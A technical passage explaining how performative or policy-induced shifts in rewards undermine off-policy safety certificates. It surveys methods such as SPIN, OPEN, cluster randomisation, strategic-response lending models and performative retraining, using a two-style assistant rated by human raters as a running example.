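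Choosing a more varied baseline doesn't solve the general problem. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much data a learner needs if it has to fix its data-collecting policy in advance. With S states, K actions and episodes of length H, finding a policy within ε of the best can require a number of episodes on the order of

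K^min(S − 1, H) / ε².

For two styles, 100 steps and more than 100 possible conditions, the numerator is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With two conditions, such as fresh and tired, the numerator is 2. The growth remains exponential even if the data-collecting policy is already nearly optimal. The result concerns finding a near-optimal policy, which is harder than testing one known candidate, but it shows why short responses and small recorded states both help.

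### A thousand histories or one

The 20,000 ratings might come from 1,000 people who each rated 20 answers. If each person reacts only to what they read, the company has 1,000 histories, which are independent if the people are.

Now suppose the raters discuss answers with one another and develop a shared standard that depends on the assistant's overall mixture of styles. Their ratings then form a single history, however many raters there are. With one history scored from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's margin at 5% risk is about 1.22, which is wider than the scale itself.

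One long history can be enough if the process keeps returning to all the relevant states. A rater pool whose patience rose and fell many times might provide such a history. Chandak and colleagues point out that public health does not provide one, because nobody can revisit past decades or restart them under another treatment policy. A rater pool that permanently changes its standards has the same problem.

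A shared response is easier to handle if the analyst knows the rule behind it. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (Guo, Jordan and Zhou, 2022) considers a ride-sharing platform that offers drivers incentives and then matches them with riders. The incentives affect each driver separately, but revenue depends on the final matches. The analyst can estimate the individual effects from data and then calculate the matches, because the platform's matching problem is known. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a group of raters will revise its standards.

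### What a small trial misses

The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes that the treatment given to one unit doesn't affect another unit's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect *interference*.

Assigning each rater to a single policy reveals the loss only if each rater's standard depends only on the answers that rater reads. If the whole pool shares one standard and 1% of the raters get the all-B policy, the overall share of style A falls only from 25% to 24.75%. The trial then shows a gain of about 0.025, although full deployment would produce a loss of the same size. A longer trial would not help, because almost all the answers that shape the shared standard would still come from the baseline.

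*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in online markets. Its simplest model has one rental home. Suppose a customer arrives in half of all periods, and an occupied home has a 50% chance of becoming free each period. A new web page raises the chance that a customer books a free home from 40% to 50%. Showing the page to everyone would raise bookings by about 0.024 per period. A test that shows it to a random half of customers would measure a gain of 0.034, because the extra bookings leave the home occupied for customers in both groups.

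The enlarged-state argument works here in principle, because off-policy evaluation can give an unbiased estimate if the log records whether each home is free. But Farias and colleagues prove that in this model the variance of any unbiased estimator grows exponentially with the number of homes. Instead of comparing the two actions' immediate rewards, they propose comparing their long-run values while the experiment is running. If the treatment changes transition probabilities by an amount δ, the remaining bias is proportional to δ², and the variance in the rental model grows only in proportion to the number of homes. The method therefore works well for small changes but is less reliable for large ones.

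The other remedy is to change the experiment by using *cluster randomisation*, which assigns whole groups of interacting units to the same treatment. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary randomisation in a test of higher fees on Airbnb. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25% of the clusters, they randomised each listing individually. In the other 75%, they gave all the listings in a cluster the same treatment.

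With ordinary randomisation, the higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Cluster randomisation lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to about 0.277. A guest put off by one listing's fee can book a similar listing with a lower fee, so the difference between the groups includes both the lost booking and the gained one. If fees rise everywhere, guests no longer have that alternative. The true bias may be larger than 20%, since guests can also choose between clusters.

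This is direct evidence from a real platform that a partial trial can misestimate the size of an effect. But the trial exaggerated the harm because of competition for guests, so the result is not evidence that raters' standards change.

Cluster randomisation also leaves fewer independent units. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the Airbnb work, reports a second test that changed the prices Airbnb suggested to hosts. By the point estimates, interference accounted for 54% of the apparent loss, but the difference between the two designs was not statistically significant. An assistant company with 40 separate rater pools could give half of them the all-B policy and observe the fall to 0.50, but it would have only 40 units to compare, however many ratings it collected.

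Alternating the whole pool between policies daily would avoid mixing the policies, but yesterday's answers might still affect today's ratings. Holtz and colleagues describe the same weakness for Airbnb, where guests may return over days or weeks before booking.

### Responses to knowing the policy

Some responses don't depend on experience at all. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) imagine testing a self-driving car that randomly chooses careful or aggressive driving each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. Once people learn that such cars always drive carefully, they may cut in front of them more often, which makes trips longer and removes some of the safety benefit.

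One framework lets rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. An example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who knows the agent's policy decides beforehand whether to fill a box. If the policy takes only that box with probability p, that action earns 10p on average, and taking a second box as well earns 5 + 10p. At p = 0.9, the two actions earn 9 and 14, and the policy averages 9.5. Importance weighting therefore gives an estimate of 14 for always taking both boxes, but the predictor would then leave the first box empty and the policy would earn 5.

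The company could add "what raters have heard about the assistant" to the state, which makes the rules fixed again. But if every rater in the log has heard that the assistant mixes its styles, the log contains no ratings from people who have heard that it always uses B, even where the assistant happened to give several B answers in a row. To measure how raters respond to hearing that, the company would have to announce a real switch to B in some separate rater pools, or find earlier data from such an announcement.

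### Where the objection succeeds

Google's studies of *ads blindness*, in which users learn to ignore advertisements, nearly meet the conditions the objection needs. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) explains that the immediate effect in an experiment does not always predict the effect after users change their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to measure the difference.

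One group of users sees a changed set of advertisements for about three months. A second group sees the same changed advertisements, but its members are drawn anew each day from a large pool of users who normally see the unchanged ones. Both groups see the same advertisements on any given day, so a difference in their behaviour comes from what they saw before.

For a candidate policy π and baseline b, this comparison estimates the response term, V(π | π) − V(π | b). If the two-style assistant's raters reacted individually, the long-term group would average 0.50 and the daily group 0.55, a response of −0.05. A response that developed within a single day would affect both groups, so the difference would capture only part of it.

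Google tracked ten changes in this way. Users' willingness to click gradually approached a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The method worked because Google had many users, and they mostly reacted to their own experience. But Google had to show the candidate policy to some users for months, which safe policy improvement from a baseline log was meant to avoid. Hohnhold and colleagues also note that experiments on users can't capture how advertisers react.

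| Response to the all-B policy | Can the baseline log show it? | Trial that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness, recorded before each answer | Yes, if both styles reach fresh and tired raters often enough | None needed |
| Unrecorded boredom over ten answers | With millions of ratings | Short trial with separate raters |
| Unrecorded boredom over months | Not in practice | Long trial with separate raters |
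| A standard shared by the whole pool | Not from one history at a fixed mixture | Trial with separate pools |
| Reaction to an announcement | No | Announced switch in separate pools |

The easiest case for the company is if raters tire during the working day and recover overnight. Each rater's day is then a separate history, so the same 1,000 people can supply 1,000 new histories every day. If the company also asks raters how tired they are before each answer, and they reply accurately, it can include tiredness in the state and issue a certificate that accounts for it. If raters change more slowly, or the change isn't recorded, the company needs trials like Google's or assumptions about how ratings change with exposure.

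## Estimating the response from past data

A log can show how ratings change if they were already changing when the company recorded it. Three methods build on this idea. SPIN extends a trend that would continue whatever the operator did. OPEN estimates how a system's own actions affect its later rewards. A third method, designed for lending, predicts how applicants will change their finances to suit a new policy.

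### Certifying against a forecast

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, divide the log into episodes, such as days or customer visits. Each episode has its own MDP, so rewards and transitions can differ from one episode to the next. Their method, SPIN, aims for a certificate about a future episode:

J(candidate, episode k + n) ≥ J(baseline, episode k + n), with probability at least 1 − δ,

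where k is the last logged episode and n is how far ahead the operator wants to look. The baseline's return is a forecast too, because the baseline may do better or worse in future than it did in the log.

No method can provide this certificate if rewards may change arbitrarily. One option is to assume a limit on how much rewards and transitions can change between episodes. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound of this type, similar to the simulation lemma, but find it too loose to use. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.001 in the next-state probabilities could move the return by 9.9 per episode. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes the bound would not exclude any possible return.

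They therefore make an assumption about the return itself. For each policy,

return in episode i = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + noise.

The φ terms are functions of time that the analyst chooses, such as sine and cosine waves, and the weights w come from the data. The noise has mean zero and is independent between episodes. Conventional safe policy improvement is the special case with only a constant term, which makes the trend a horizontal line.

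Suppose the company's log covers ten months with equal numbers of ratings. Style A averages 0.45 every month, while style B falls steadily from 0.64 in the first month to 0.46 in the tenth. Style B still averages 0.55 over the whole log, so the all-B policy would pass the original calculation. Extending B's straight-line trend gives 0.44 for the eleventh month. In that month, the all-B policy would average 0.44, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.4425.

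### How SPIN tests a candidate

For each past episode, SPIN uses importance weights to estimate what the candidate would have earned. It fits the trend to these estimates, extends it to the future episode, and does the same for the baseline. It then applies the original certificate's test to the two forecasts, comparing the candidate's lower bound with the baseline's upper bound.

SPIN has only one history from which to measure the uncertainty of its forecast, so it creates artificial histories with a procedure called the *wild bootstrap*. It takes the difference between each episode's estimate and the fitted trend, reverses the sign with probability one half, and adds the result back to the trend. If the real estimate for April was 0.02 above the trend, it will be 0.02 below in about half the artificial histories. SPIN fits a new trend to each artificial history, and the spread of the resulting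 forecasts shows how far chance could have moved the real one. Each difference keeps its size, which matters because importance weights make some estimates much noisier than others.

This guarantee is weaker than one from Hoeffding's inequality. Chandak and colleagues prove that the bounds reach the chosen confidence level as the number of episodes grows without limit, if the episodes are independent and the trend has the assumed form. With a finite log, the confidence level is approximate. SPIN also saves data by reusing test data in later tests, which adds a small error.

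An experiment tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose user's interests followed a seasonal cycle. The baseline policy was nearly optimal at the start, and the permitted error rate was 5%. The experiment compared SPIN with a conventional method that assumes fixed rewards, and with a version of SPIN that forecasts the trend but deploys candidate policies without a safety test.

| | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
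|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than baseline: SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Worse than baseline: conventional method | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Worse than baseline: forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Average improvement: SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Average improvement: conventional method | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The conventional method failed most often when the change was slow. Fast change makes its estimates vary so much that the confidence intervals are wide and it usually keeps the baseline, but slow change can make the estimate wrong while leaving the intervals narrow enough for a candidate to pass. Small drift in ratings is therefore not a good reason for an operator to trust a safety certificate that assumes fixed rewards.

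SPIN stayed near the 5% target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. When nothing was changing, it improved less than the conventional method because it used some of its data to check for a trend that was not there. In a second test, on a diabetes simulator in which the patient's response to insulin varied, the returns did not exactly follow the assumed kind of trend. The two methods improved on the baseline by similar amounts, but only SPIN did so safely.

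### Why the trend must not depend on the policy

SPIN's weights correct for the baseline's actions within an episode, but not for the actions in earlier episodes that led to that episode's conditions.

In the ten-month log, style B might have declined because a competitor launched a better assistant. The decline would then probably continue under any policy, and the forecast would be reasonable. But if raters were tiring of B because three quarters of the answers used it, the all-B policy would speed up the decline, and a policy that used B less might stop it. The log could look the same in both cases. Chandak and colleagues therefore limit SPIN to changes that past actions do not affect, and exclude sudden jumps.

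SPIN would not have prevented the company's original mistake either. In that log, style B averaged 0.55 throughout because the baseline's mixture of styles never changed. SPIN would fit a horizontal line and, with enough data, approve the all-B policy.

### A robot that wears itself out

In later work, Chandak and colleagues developed OPEN to handle changes that a system causes through its own actions, with or without outside changes. Their example is the robot that earns a reward of 10 by running and 8 by walking, but wears down its motors when it runs.

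Suppose each day of running lowers the later rewards for both running and walking by 1%. After n days of running, another day of running earns 10 × 0.99ⁿ. This is 8.02 after 22 days. After 23 days it is 7.94, which is less than the 8 that a robot with unworn motors would earn by walking. The total earned by always walking overtakes the total from always running on day 48.

On any single day, running still earns more than walking. After 23 days of running, for example, running earns 7.94 and walking on the same worn motors earns 6.35.

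OPEN replaces the assumption of a fixed reward with an assumption about how returns change. Let J(i) be the return that policy π would earn in episode i. The assumption has two parts:

1. The rule for how J changes from one episode to the next is itself fixed, although it may depend on which policy is running.
2. The current value of J contains everything needed to predict the next value for any given choice of running policy.

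An analyst who knows what running would earn the robot today can predict what it would earn tomorrow if the robot runs in the meantime, and what it would earn if the robot walks. The analyst doesn't need to measure the motors. If one past value is not enough, the method can use several. For instance, a return that follows a regular wave may have the same value while rising and while falling, but the last two values show its direction.

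This assumption also lets the analyst learn from a single history, because OPEN treats each pair of consecutive days as an example of the same rule. Treating the whole history as one episode in a larger fixed process would leave only one example.

### Weighting twice

Suppose the logged policy runs on a random 25% of days, and the candidate always runs. Running would earn 10 today.

Ordinary importance weighting can estimate what running would earn on each logged day. But the robot ran on only a quarter of those days, so its motors wore out slowly. If the reward for running starts at 10, its expected value the next day is 0.25 × 9.9 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.975. Extending this trend predicts a loss of 0.025 after the first day, but the candidate would cause a loss of 0.1.

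OPEN also weights tomorrow's estimate by today's action. The weight is 1/0.25 = 4 if the robot ran today and 0 if it walked. The corrected estimate is 0.25 × 4 × 9.9 = 9.9, which is the correct value.

Chandak and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 1. Let G(i + 1) be the actual return in the next episode, and let ρ(i) and ρ(i + 1) be the importance weights of the two whole episodes. Then the expected value of J(i + 1) if the candidate runs in episode i is the average of

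ρ(i) · ρ(i + 1) · G(i + 1)

over the pairs of episodes that the logged policies might produce from the same starting condition. The first weight corrects for how the system's actions changed the environment. The second corrects for how the system then acted in the changed environment.

The proof uses the same cancellation as the original certificate. The probability of a pair of episodes includes the policy's choices in each episode and the rule by which the first episode changes the environment for the second. That rule is the same for the logged policy and the candidate, so it cancels from the ratio even if the rewards themselves differ from day to day.

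The double weighting needs more data because only one pair of days in 16 consists of two running days, and each such pair has a weight of 16. If the next condition depends directly on actions in several earlier episodes, the calculation needs a weight for each of them, which brings back the exponential growth that affects long histories. The first weight, ρ(i), is unnecessary if the change comes only from outside, and both weights equal 1 if the candidate produced the log.

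### Removing noise from the regression

The analyst next estimates the rule from the weighted data. In the simplest case, J(i + 1) is on average θ · J(i), where θ is an unknown number. For a robot that always runs, θ = 0.99. The analyst can then forecast J any number of days ahead by repeatedly multiplying by θ.

But the analyst can't observe J(i) and has only an estimate, Ĵ(i). With unworn motors, this estimate is 4 × 10 = 40 on a day when the robot ran and 0 on a day when it walked. The average is correct, but every individual estimate is far from 10.

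Noise in the input of a regression can bias the result even with unlimited data. Chandak and colleagues analyse this by treating the errors in the input and the target as uncorrelated. The ordinary estimate of θ then approaches

θ × (mean square of the true returns) / (mean square of the true returns + mean square of the noise).

If the noise and the true returns had the same mean square, an analyst would estimate θ as about 0.50 instead of 0.99, and would forecast that the robot's earnings would halve every day.

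OPEN corrects this with an *instrumental variable*, an additional quantity that is related to the true input but unrelated to the error in measuring it. The previous episode's estimate, Ĵ(i − 1), has both properties. It is related to J(i) because the motors change little overnight, and its covariance with the error in Ĵ(i) is zero. OPEN first uses Ĵ(i − 1) to predict Ĵ(i), then uses the prediction as the input when estimating θ. For this simple case, the two steps reduce to

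estimate of θ = Σ Ĵ(i − 1) · ρ(i) · Ĵ(i + 1) / Σ Ĵ(i − 1) · Ĵ(i).

As the log grows, the errors average out of both sums and the estimate approaches the true θ. If the instrument is only weakly related to the input, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the estimate unstable. Another version reduces the variance by weighting the regression's squared errors instead of its targets.

### What OPEN achieved in simulation

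Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot and three other simulated problems. In a version of mountain car, faster driving weakened the engine. In a diabetes problem, the patient's body changed regardless of treatment. In a problem about dispatching air ambulances, the rate of emergencies varied regardless of the policy, while frequent use wore out the vehicles. Each log had 2,000 episodes, and the task was to predict a new policy's return over the next 200. To find the correct answer, they copied the simulator at the end of the log and ran the new policy in the copies.

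The experiments compared OPEN with a method that ignored change, one that used only the last 400 episodes, and one that fitted an outside trend as SPIN does. OPEN's predictions were often much more accurate, even in the diabetes problem, where the actions caused none of the change. In the robot problem, it correctly predicted that the decline would speed up after a switch to a policy that ran more often. Its errors could still be large when conditions changed quickly, because the weights made the estimates noisy.

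Chandak and colleagues prove that OPEN finds the correct rule when one past return is enough and the relationships are linear. Their experiments went beyond this theory by using 400 past terms and different instruments, because the previous estimate alone was too noisy to be a good instrument.

OPEN also gives no confidence interval, so it cannot provide an improvement certificate. Chandak and colleagues say that using it unmodified in a safety-critical setting would be irresponsible. An operator may have to choose between a confidence interval that wrongly assumes fixed rewards and a forecast that allows for change but has no stated error.

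The company couldn't apply OPEN usefully to its existing log, because the assistant mixed the two styles every day, so no day had only B answers. It could instead use one style for each whole day, choosing A on a random 25% of days. Some B days would then follow A days and others would follow B days. OPEN relies on carry-over from one day to the next, which spoils an ordinary alternating trial. If the effects last no more than a day or show up in the daily averages, the company could learn from the new log how raters respond to repeated B days.

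### Applicants who adapt to a lending policy

People may also respond to a policy by changing the information it uses. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies a bank that decides on loans using features such as an applicant's debt and savings. Applicants may pay off debt to meet the bank's criteria, so a new policy can change who appears to be a good customer.

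In their model, the bank approves an applicant with features x with probability π(x). It gives each rejected applicant at least two alternative sets of features, with the probability of approval for each. For example, it might suggest paying off one credit card or all of them. The applicant can make one of the suggested changes and apply again, or do nothing. The bank then records its profit.

Let t be the first decision, x′ the applicant's features after any change, and t′ the final decision. The value of a policy is the sum, over all combinations, of

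P(x, t) · P(x′ | x, t) · P(t′ | x′, x, t) · E[profit | x′, t′].

The first factor describes who applies and what the bank first decides. The second is the applicants' response, the third is the bank's final decision, and the fourth is the expected profit. The bank knows its own policy and can observe who applies, so the first and third factors are straightforward. It can estimate the fourth from the log if profit depends on final features and decisions in the same way under every policy. The main problem is predicting the second factor for a new policy.

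The bank can estimate the response from past data only if it sees applicants' features before they change them. Suppose two people apply with low debt. One always had low debt, while the other paid off a large amount to meet the bank's published criteria. Under a policy that no longer rewarded low debt, the first person would apply with the same features and the second would not, but the bank can't tell them apart from a log of their final features.

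Vo and colleagues therefore have the bank withhold its advice until after the first application, an approach they call *local disclosure*. The log then contains each rejected applicant's original features, the suggestions they received and the change they made. A company running an assistant has similar records when users rewrite a question after a poor reply, but it would no longer record the original wording if a published guide taught users how to phrase questions before they asked.

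### Inferring what a change costs people

The model assumes that an applicant chooses the option with the highest value of

π(x′) − α · d(x, x′).

Here d is the basic cost, in time, effort or money, of making a change. The bank knows d, which is the same function for everyone, but does not know α, which measures how strongly a particular applicant feels that cost.

An applicant's choice gives a range for α. Suppose doing nothing leaves the approval probability at 0.2, a small change costing 1 raises it to 0.5, and a large change costing 3 raises it to 0.7. Applicants with α below 0.1 choose the large change, those between 0.1 and 0.3 choose the small one, and those above 0.3 do nothing.

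If a new policy raises the approval probability after the large change to 0.9, the large change becomes worthwhile for anyone with α below 0.2. The bank has to predict how many of the people who made the small change have an α between 0.1 and 0.2, but it can't determine this from their recorded choices alone.

Vo and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that α has a *log-normal* distribution, meaning its logarithm is normally distributed. The average of the logarithm may depend on the applicant's original features, but its spread is the same for everyone. They argue that many influences, such as spare time and motivation, may multiply together to determine how hard a change feels. They then pick the log-normal distribution that makes the recorded choices most probable.

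For a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm, the predicted responses are:

| Applicant's choice | Logged policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large change | 34% | 61% |
| Small change | 41% | 14% |
| No change | 24% | 24% |

The logged choices would be the same if every small-change applicant had an α just above 0.1, or if every one had an α just below 0.3. Without the log-normal assumption, the share making the large change under the new policy could be anywhere from 34% to 76%. Logs with more varied offers would narrow this range, and the proof that the method finds the true distribution requires some such variation.

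### The doubly robust estimate

Vo and colleagues combine a model of profits with importance weights:

estimated value = predicted profit under the new policy + average of [weight × (actual profit − predicted profit)].

The weight is the probability of the bank's first decision, the applicant's change in features and the bank's final decision under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the logged policy. It therefore accounts for the applicant's predicted response as well as the bank's decisions.

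If the response model is correct, the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows, provided that either the profit model is correct or the logged policy gives a positive probability to everything that could happen under the new policy. But both parts of the formula use the response model, so neither condition protects the estimate against mistakes about how people behave.

In simulations with between 1,000 and 11,000 applicants, the estimates approached the true value even when either the profit model was wrong or the logged policy provided little coverage. They remained wrong when the researchers deliberately used incorrect parameters for the cost model. A test using 200,000 artificial records generated from 1,000 real ones in a German credit dataset gave similar results. The responses and profits in that test were also simulated, so neither test included real applicants' responses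 to a new policy.

Another simulation included 1,000 "irrational" applicants who, instead of doing nothing, sometimes chose features at random. The method discarded those who moved outside the bank's suggestions. The resulting bias shrank as the researchers added more applicants who followed the model, but this also reduced the irrational applicants' share of the data. The result does not show that the bias would disappear if that share stayed constant.

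Vo and colleagues allow people's features to respond to the policy but hold the profit from a given set of features fixed. They therefore assume that someone who clears a debt to qualify is as profitable, on average, as someone with the same final features who never had the debt. This could fail if applicants cleared their debts by secretly borrowing from relatives. They acknowledge that strategic behaviour can break the link between features and outcomes, but leave that problem for later work. In the terms used for auto-induced shift, their method handles a change in the inputs but not in how a given input leads to an outcome, so it would not cover raters who tire of style B.

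### What has to be in the log

All three methods allow rewards to change but assume that the response follows a fixed rule, which an analyst can learn from past data.

| | SPIN | OPEN | Lending method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of change | Outside events | Outside events and past actions | People altering their features |
| What the log must contain | A trend over many episodes, with coverage of the candidate's actions | Consecutive episodes that show how the candidate's actions affect later returns | Original features, suggestions, choices and profits |
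| What stays fixed | The form of the trend, whichever policy runs | The rule for how returns change between episodes | Basic costs, the distribution of α, and profit for given final features and decision |
| Result | Approximate confidence bound | Forecast without a bound | Estimate without a bound |

These conditions are easier to satisfy than the requirement that the reward be completely fixed, and sometimes an analyst can test them. If a company has ten months of data, it can fit a trend to the first eight and check the forecast against the last two. If it has changed its policy before, it can check whether data from before the change would have predicted the response.

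Suppose the company has previously used style A for 50%, then 40%, then 30% of answers, and the ratings settled under each mixture. By the formulas for the responsive raters, style B averaged 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56, while style A averaged 0.40, 0.42 and 0.44. An analyst could fit straight lines to these numbers and predict an average of 0.50 for the all-B policy, below the current 0.524. The analyst would then correctly reject the all-B policy, which a certificate based only on the latest mixture would approve. The analyst could also use the lines to predict, correctly, that reducing the share of A to 25% would raise the average slightly, to 0.525.

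### Responses that no earlier policy provoked

Suppose raters skim when fewer than 30% of answers use style A, and all their ratings then fall by 0.30. The company's three earlier mixtures would have produced the same data. The straight lines would still predict 0.525 for the 25% mixture, but the actual average would be 0.225. Testing the lines on the earlier change from 40% to 30% would not reveal the problem, because they would predict that change perfectly.

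The two-worlds argument therefore applies to logs from several policies as well as one. Past changes help an analyst choose between rules only if the rules give different predictions for those changes. Two rules can give the same predictions for every past change and different predictions for the candidate. Preferring the straight line may be sensible, but this is a judgement about how people are likely to behave.

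Chandak and colleagues give an example where OPEN fails for the same reason. A motor may wear out with no visible effect on its performance until it suddenly breaks. Its past returns are the same as those of a motor in good condition, so OPEN cannot use them to predict the failure.

A log can be too short to show a response that a longer one would have shown. Suppose the robot's motors burn out after ten consecutive days of running. A policy that runs on a random 25% of days has about a one in a million chance of running on all ten days of any given ten-day stretch, so a log of 2,000 days would almost certainly contain no burnout. OPEN might correctly estimate the daily loss of 1% and still miss the failure that the always-run policy would cause on its tenth day.

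In lending, a new policy might make approval so likely for applicants with one set of features that a business starts selling false documents to match it. Changing those features would then cost less, and the people who appeared to have them would repay less often than before. If the documents matched one of the bank's suggestions, checking for unexpected changes would not reveal the fraud. The bank might discover it only after deployment, when the new customers failed to repay.

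## Guarantees renewed at each deployment

A company that can't predict how raters will respond to a new policy can change the policy slightly, measure the response, and compute a new certificate before changing it further. Each certificate then covers only one stage, and its data come from raters who have experienced the latest policy.

### One stage of the two-style assistant

Suppose the company lowers the share of style A from 25% to 15% instead of removing it. Reweighting the log gives a predicted average of 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.535, a certified gain of 0.010. By the formulas for the responsive raters, style A's average then rises to 0.47 and style B's falls to 0.53, so the company records 0.15 × 0.47 + 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.521. This is 0.004 below the baseline of 0.525. A full switch to B would have lowered the average by 0.025.

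Smaller stages need more data because their gains are smaller. With a 5% risk for each bound, certifying the all-B policy with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 13,000 ratings, while certifying the 15% policy takes about 68,000. Measuring the loss afterwards would take about 375,000 ratings under each policy, because the company would have to distinguish 0.521 from 0.525.

The average rating for each style gives an earlier warning. Style B's average falls by 0.02, five times as much as the overall average does, and about 19,000 ratings under each policy are enough to detect that fall. The overall average falls less because the assistant now uses the better-rated style more often and the ratings of style A have risen.

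### How every certificate can pass while ratings fall

Suppose the company checks only whether its current raters prefer B to A. The raters still prefer B after the first stage, so the company lowers the share of A to 5% and then to zero.

| Change in the share of A | Average before | Predicted average | Recorded average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 15% | 0.525 | 0.535 | 0.521 |
| 15% to 5% | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.509 |
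| 5% to 0% | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

With enough ratings, all three certificates pass, and each is true of the raters who supplied its data. The certified gains add up to 0.017, yet the average falls by 0.025. To prevent this, the company has to compare the average it records after each stage with the original 0.525 and return to the baseline if it is lower.

Researchers call this process *repeated retraining*. At each round, the learner finds the best policy for the process that its last policy produced, deploys it, and starts again. Mandal and colleagues define two different policies that such a learner might reach. In the notation V(policy | process), a policy π is *performatively stable* if

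V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every policy π′,

and *performatively optimal* if

V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every policy π′.

A policy is stable if it is the best response to the process it has produced, so retraining gives no reason to leave it. A policy is optimal if it has the highest return once the process has responded to each policy. The all-B policy is stable because raters who see only B give both styles 0.50. The 25% baseline is optimal but not stable. Its raters prefer B, so an engineer can always find accurate evidence for abandoning it.

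### When retraining converges

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining settles down under certain conditions. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, d(s, a), which is the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. For the assistant, this is just the share of each style. At each round, the learner maximises

expected return − (λ/2) × (sum of the squares of all d(s, a)).

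The second term is a *regulariser*, a penalty that makes the solution change less abruptly. It is smallest when the policy divides its choices evenly. The proof also assumes bounded sensitivity, with ε_r limiting the change in rewards and ε_p the change in transitions per unit of change in d. Their Theorem 1 states that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

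where S is the number of states.

The assistant has S = 1, ε_r = 0.2, ε_p = 0 and γ = 0, so λ must be above 4.8. With λ = 5, the first round of retraining raises the share of A from 25% to 49%, and later rounds settle at about 48%. The company has met every condition of the theorem, and retraining has converged to a policy with an average rating of about 0.504, which is 0.021 below the baseline. Without the penalty, retraining would have reached the all-B policy in one round and scored 0.50.

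The required penalty also grows quickly for longer tasks. At γ = 0.9, it is 10,000 times as large as at γ = 0, although the highest possible return is only 10 times as large. Mandal and colleagues prove a similar result for a learner that takes one gradient step per deployment instead of solving the whole problem, so taking smaller steps still guarantees convergence but not improvement.

### Searching for the optimal policy

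Chen and Huang aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm estimates how the performative value changes with the policy by comparing the returns of slightly different policies after the process has responded to each.

In the two-style example, a company using A for 15% of answers could try 14% and 16%. The average ratings would be about 0.5202 and 0.5218, so it should use A more. At 24% and 26% the averages are equal, so it would stay at 25%. Unlike a baseline log, this comparison includes how ratings respond to the change in policy. But by Hoeffding's inequality, the company would need about 2.3 million ratings under each policy to tell 0.5202 from 0.5218.

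Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, on four conditions:

- Rewards and transitions have bounded sensitivity to the policy.
- The rate at which they respond also changes gradually.
- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
- The regulariser, here a bonus for randomness in the policy's choices, is strong enough to outweigh the response of the process.

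The optimum in the theorem includes this bonus. For the assistant, the formula requires a bonus coefficient of at least about 1.13. At 1.14, the policy with the highest total of rating and bonus uses style A for 46% of answers and has an average rating of about 0.507, which is still lower than the baseline's. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The assistant's average rating has a single peak, so following its slope would lead to using style A for 25% of answers even without a bonus.

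Neither theorem limits how badly the policies can perform during the search. A learner may have to deploy several policies worse than the baseline before it finds a better one.

### Keeping every stage within a tolerance

*Risk control* methods adjust a setting of a trained model so that its expected loss stays below a tolerance α with a stated probability. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends them to cases where the chosen setting changes the data.

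In their main example, a model predicts whether an applicant for credit will seriously fall behind on repayments. The bank accepts applicants automatically if their predicted risk is low enough, and sends the others to a human reviewer. A higher threshold means fewer automatic acceptances. The bank starts at the highest threshold, where there are no automatic acceptances and so no losses from them, and lowers it in stages.

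At each stage, it collects new cases under the current threshold. It then chooses the lowest new threshold for which

observed loss + sampling margin + τ × (current threshold − new threshold) ≤ α.

The observed loss is what the new threshold would have lost on the cases just collected. The last term allows for applicants' response to the change. The bank chooses τ, which must be at least the true sensitivity. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by the *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions of losses, which is the smallest average distance the losses must move to turn one distribution into the other.

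Suppose α is 0.30, τ is 1, the sampling margin is 0.03 and the current threshold is 0.80. A new threshold of 0.60 with an observed loss of 0.12 fails, because 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.35, which is above α. A threshold of 0.65 with an observed loss of 0.10 passes, because the total is 0.28. If the next set of cases shows an actual loss of 0.14, changes in applicants' behaviour have added only 0.04 of the 0.15 the bank allowed for, and the bank can use the remaining 0.11 for the next stage. A single certificate for the whole change would need an allowance for the full distance from the start.

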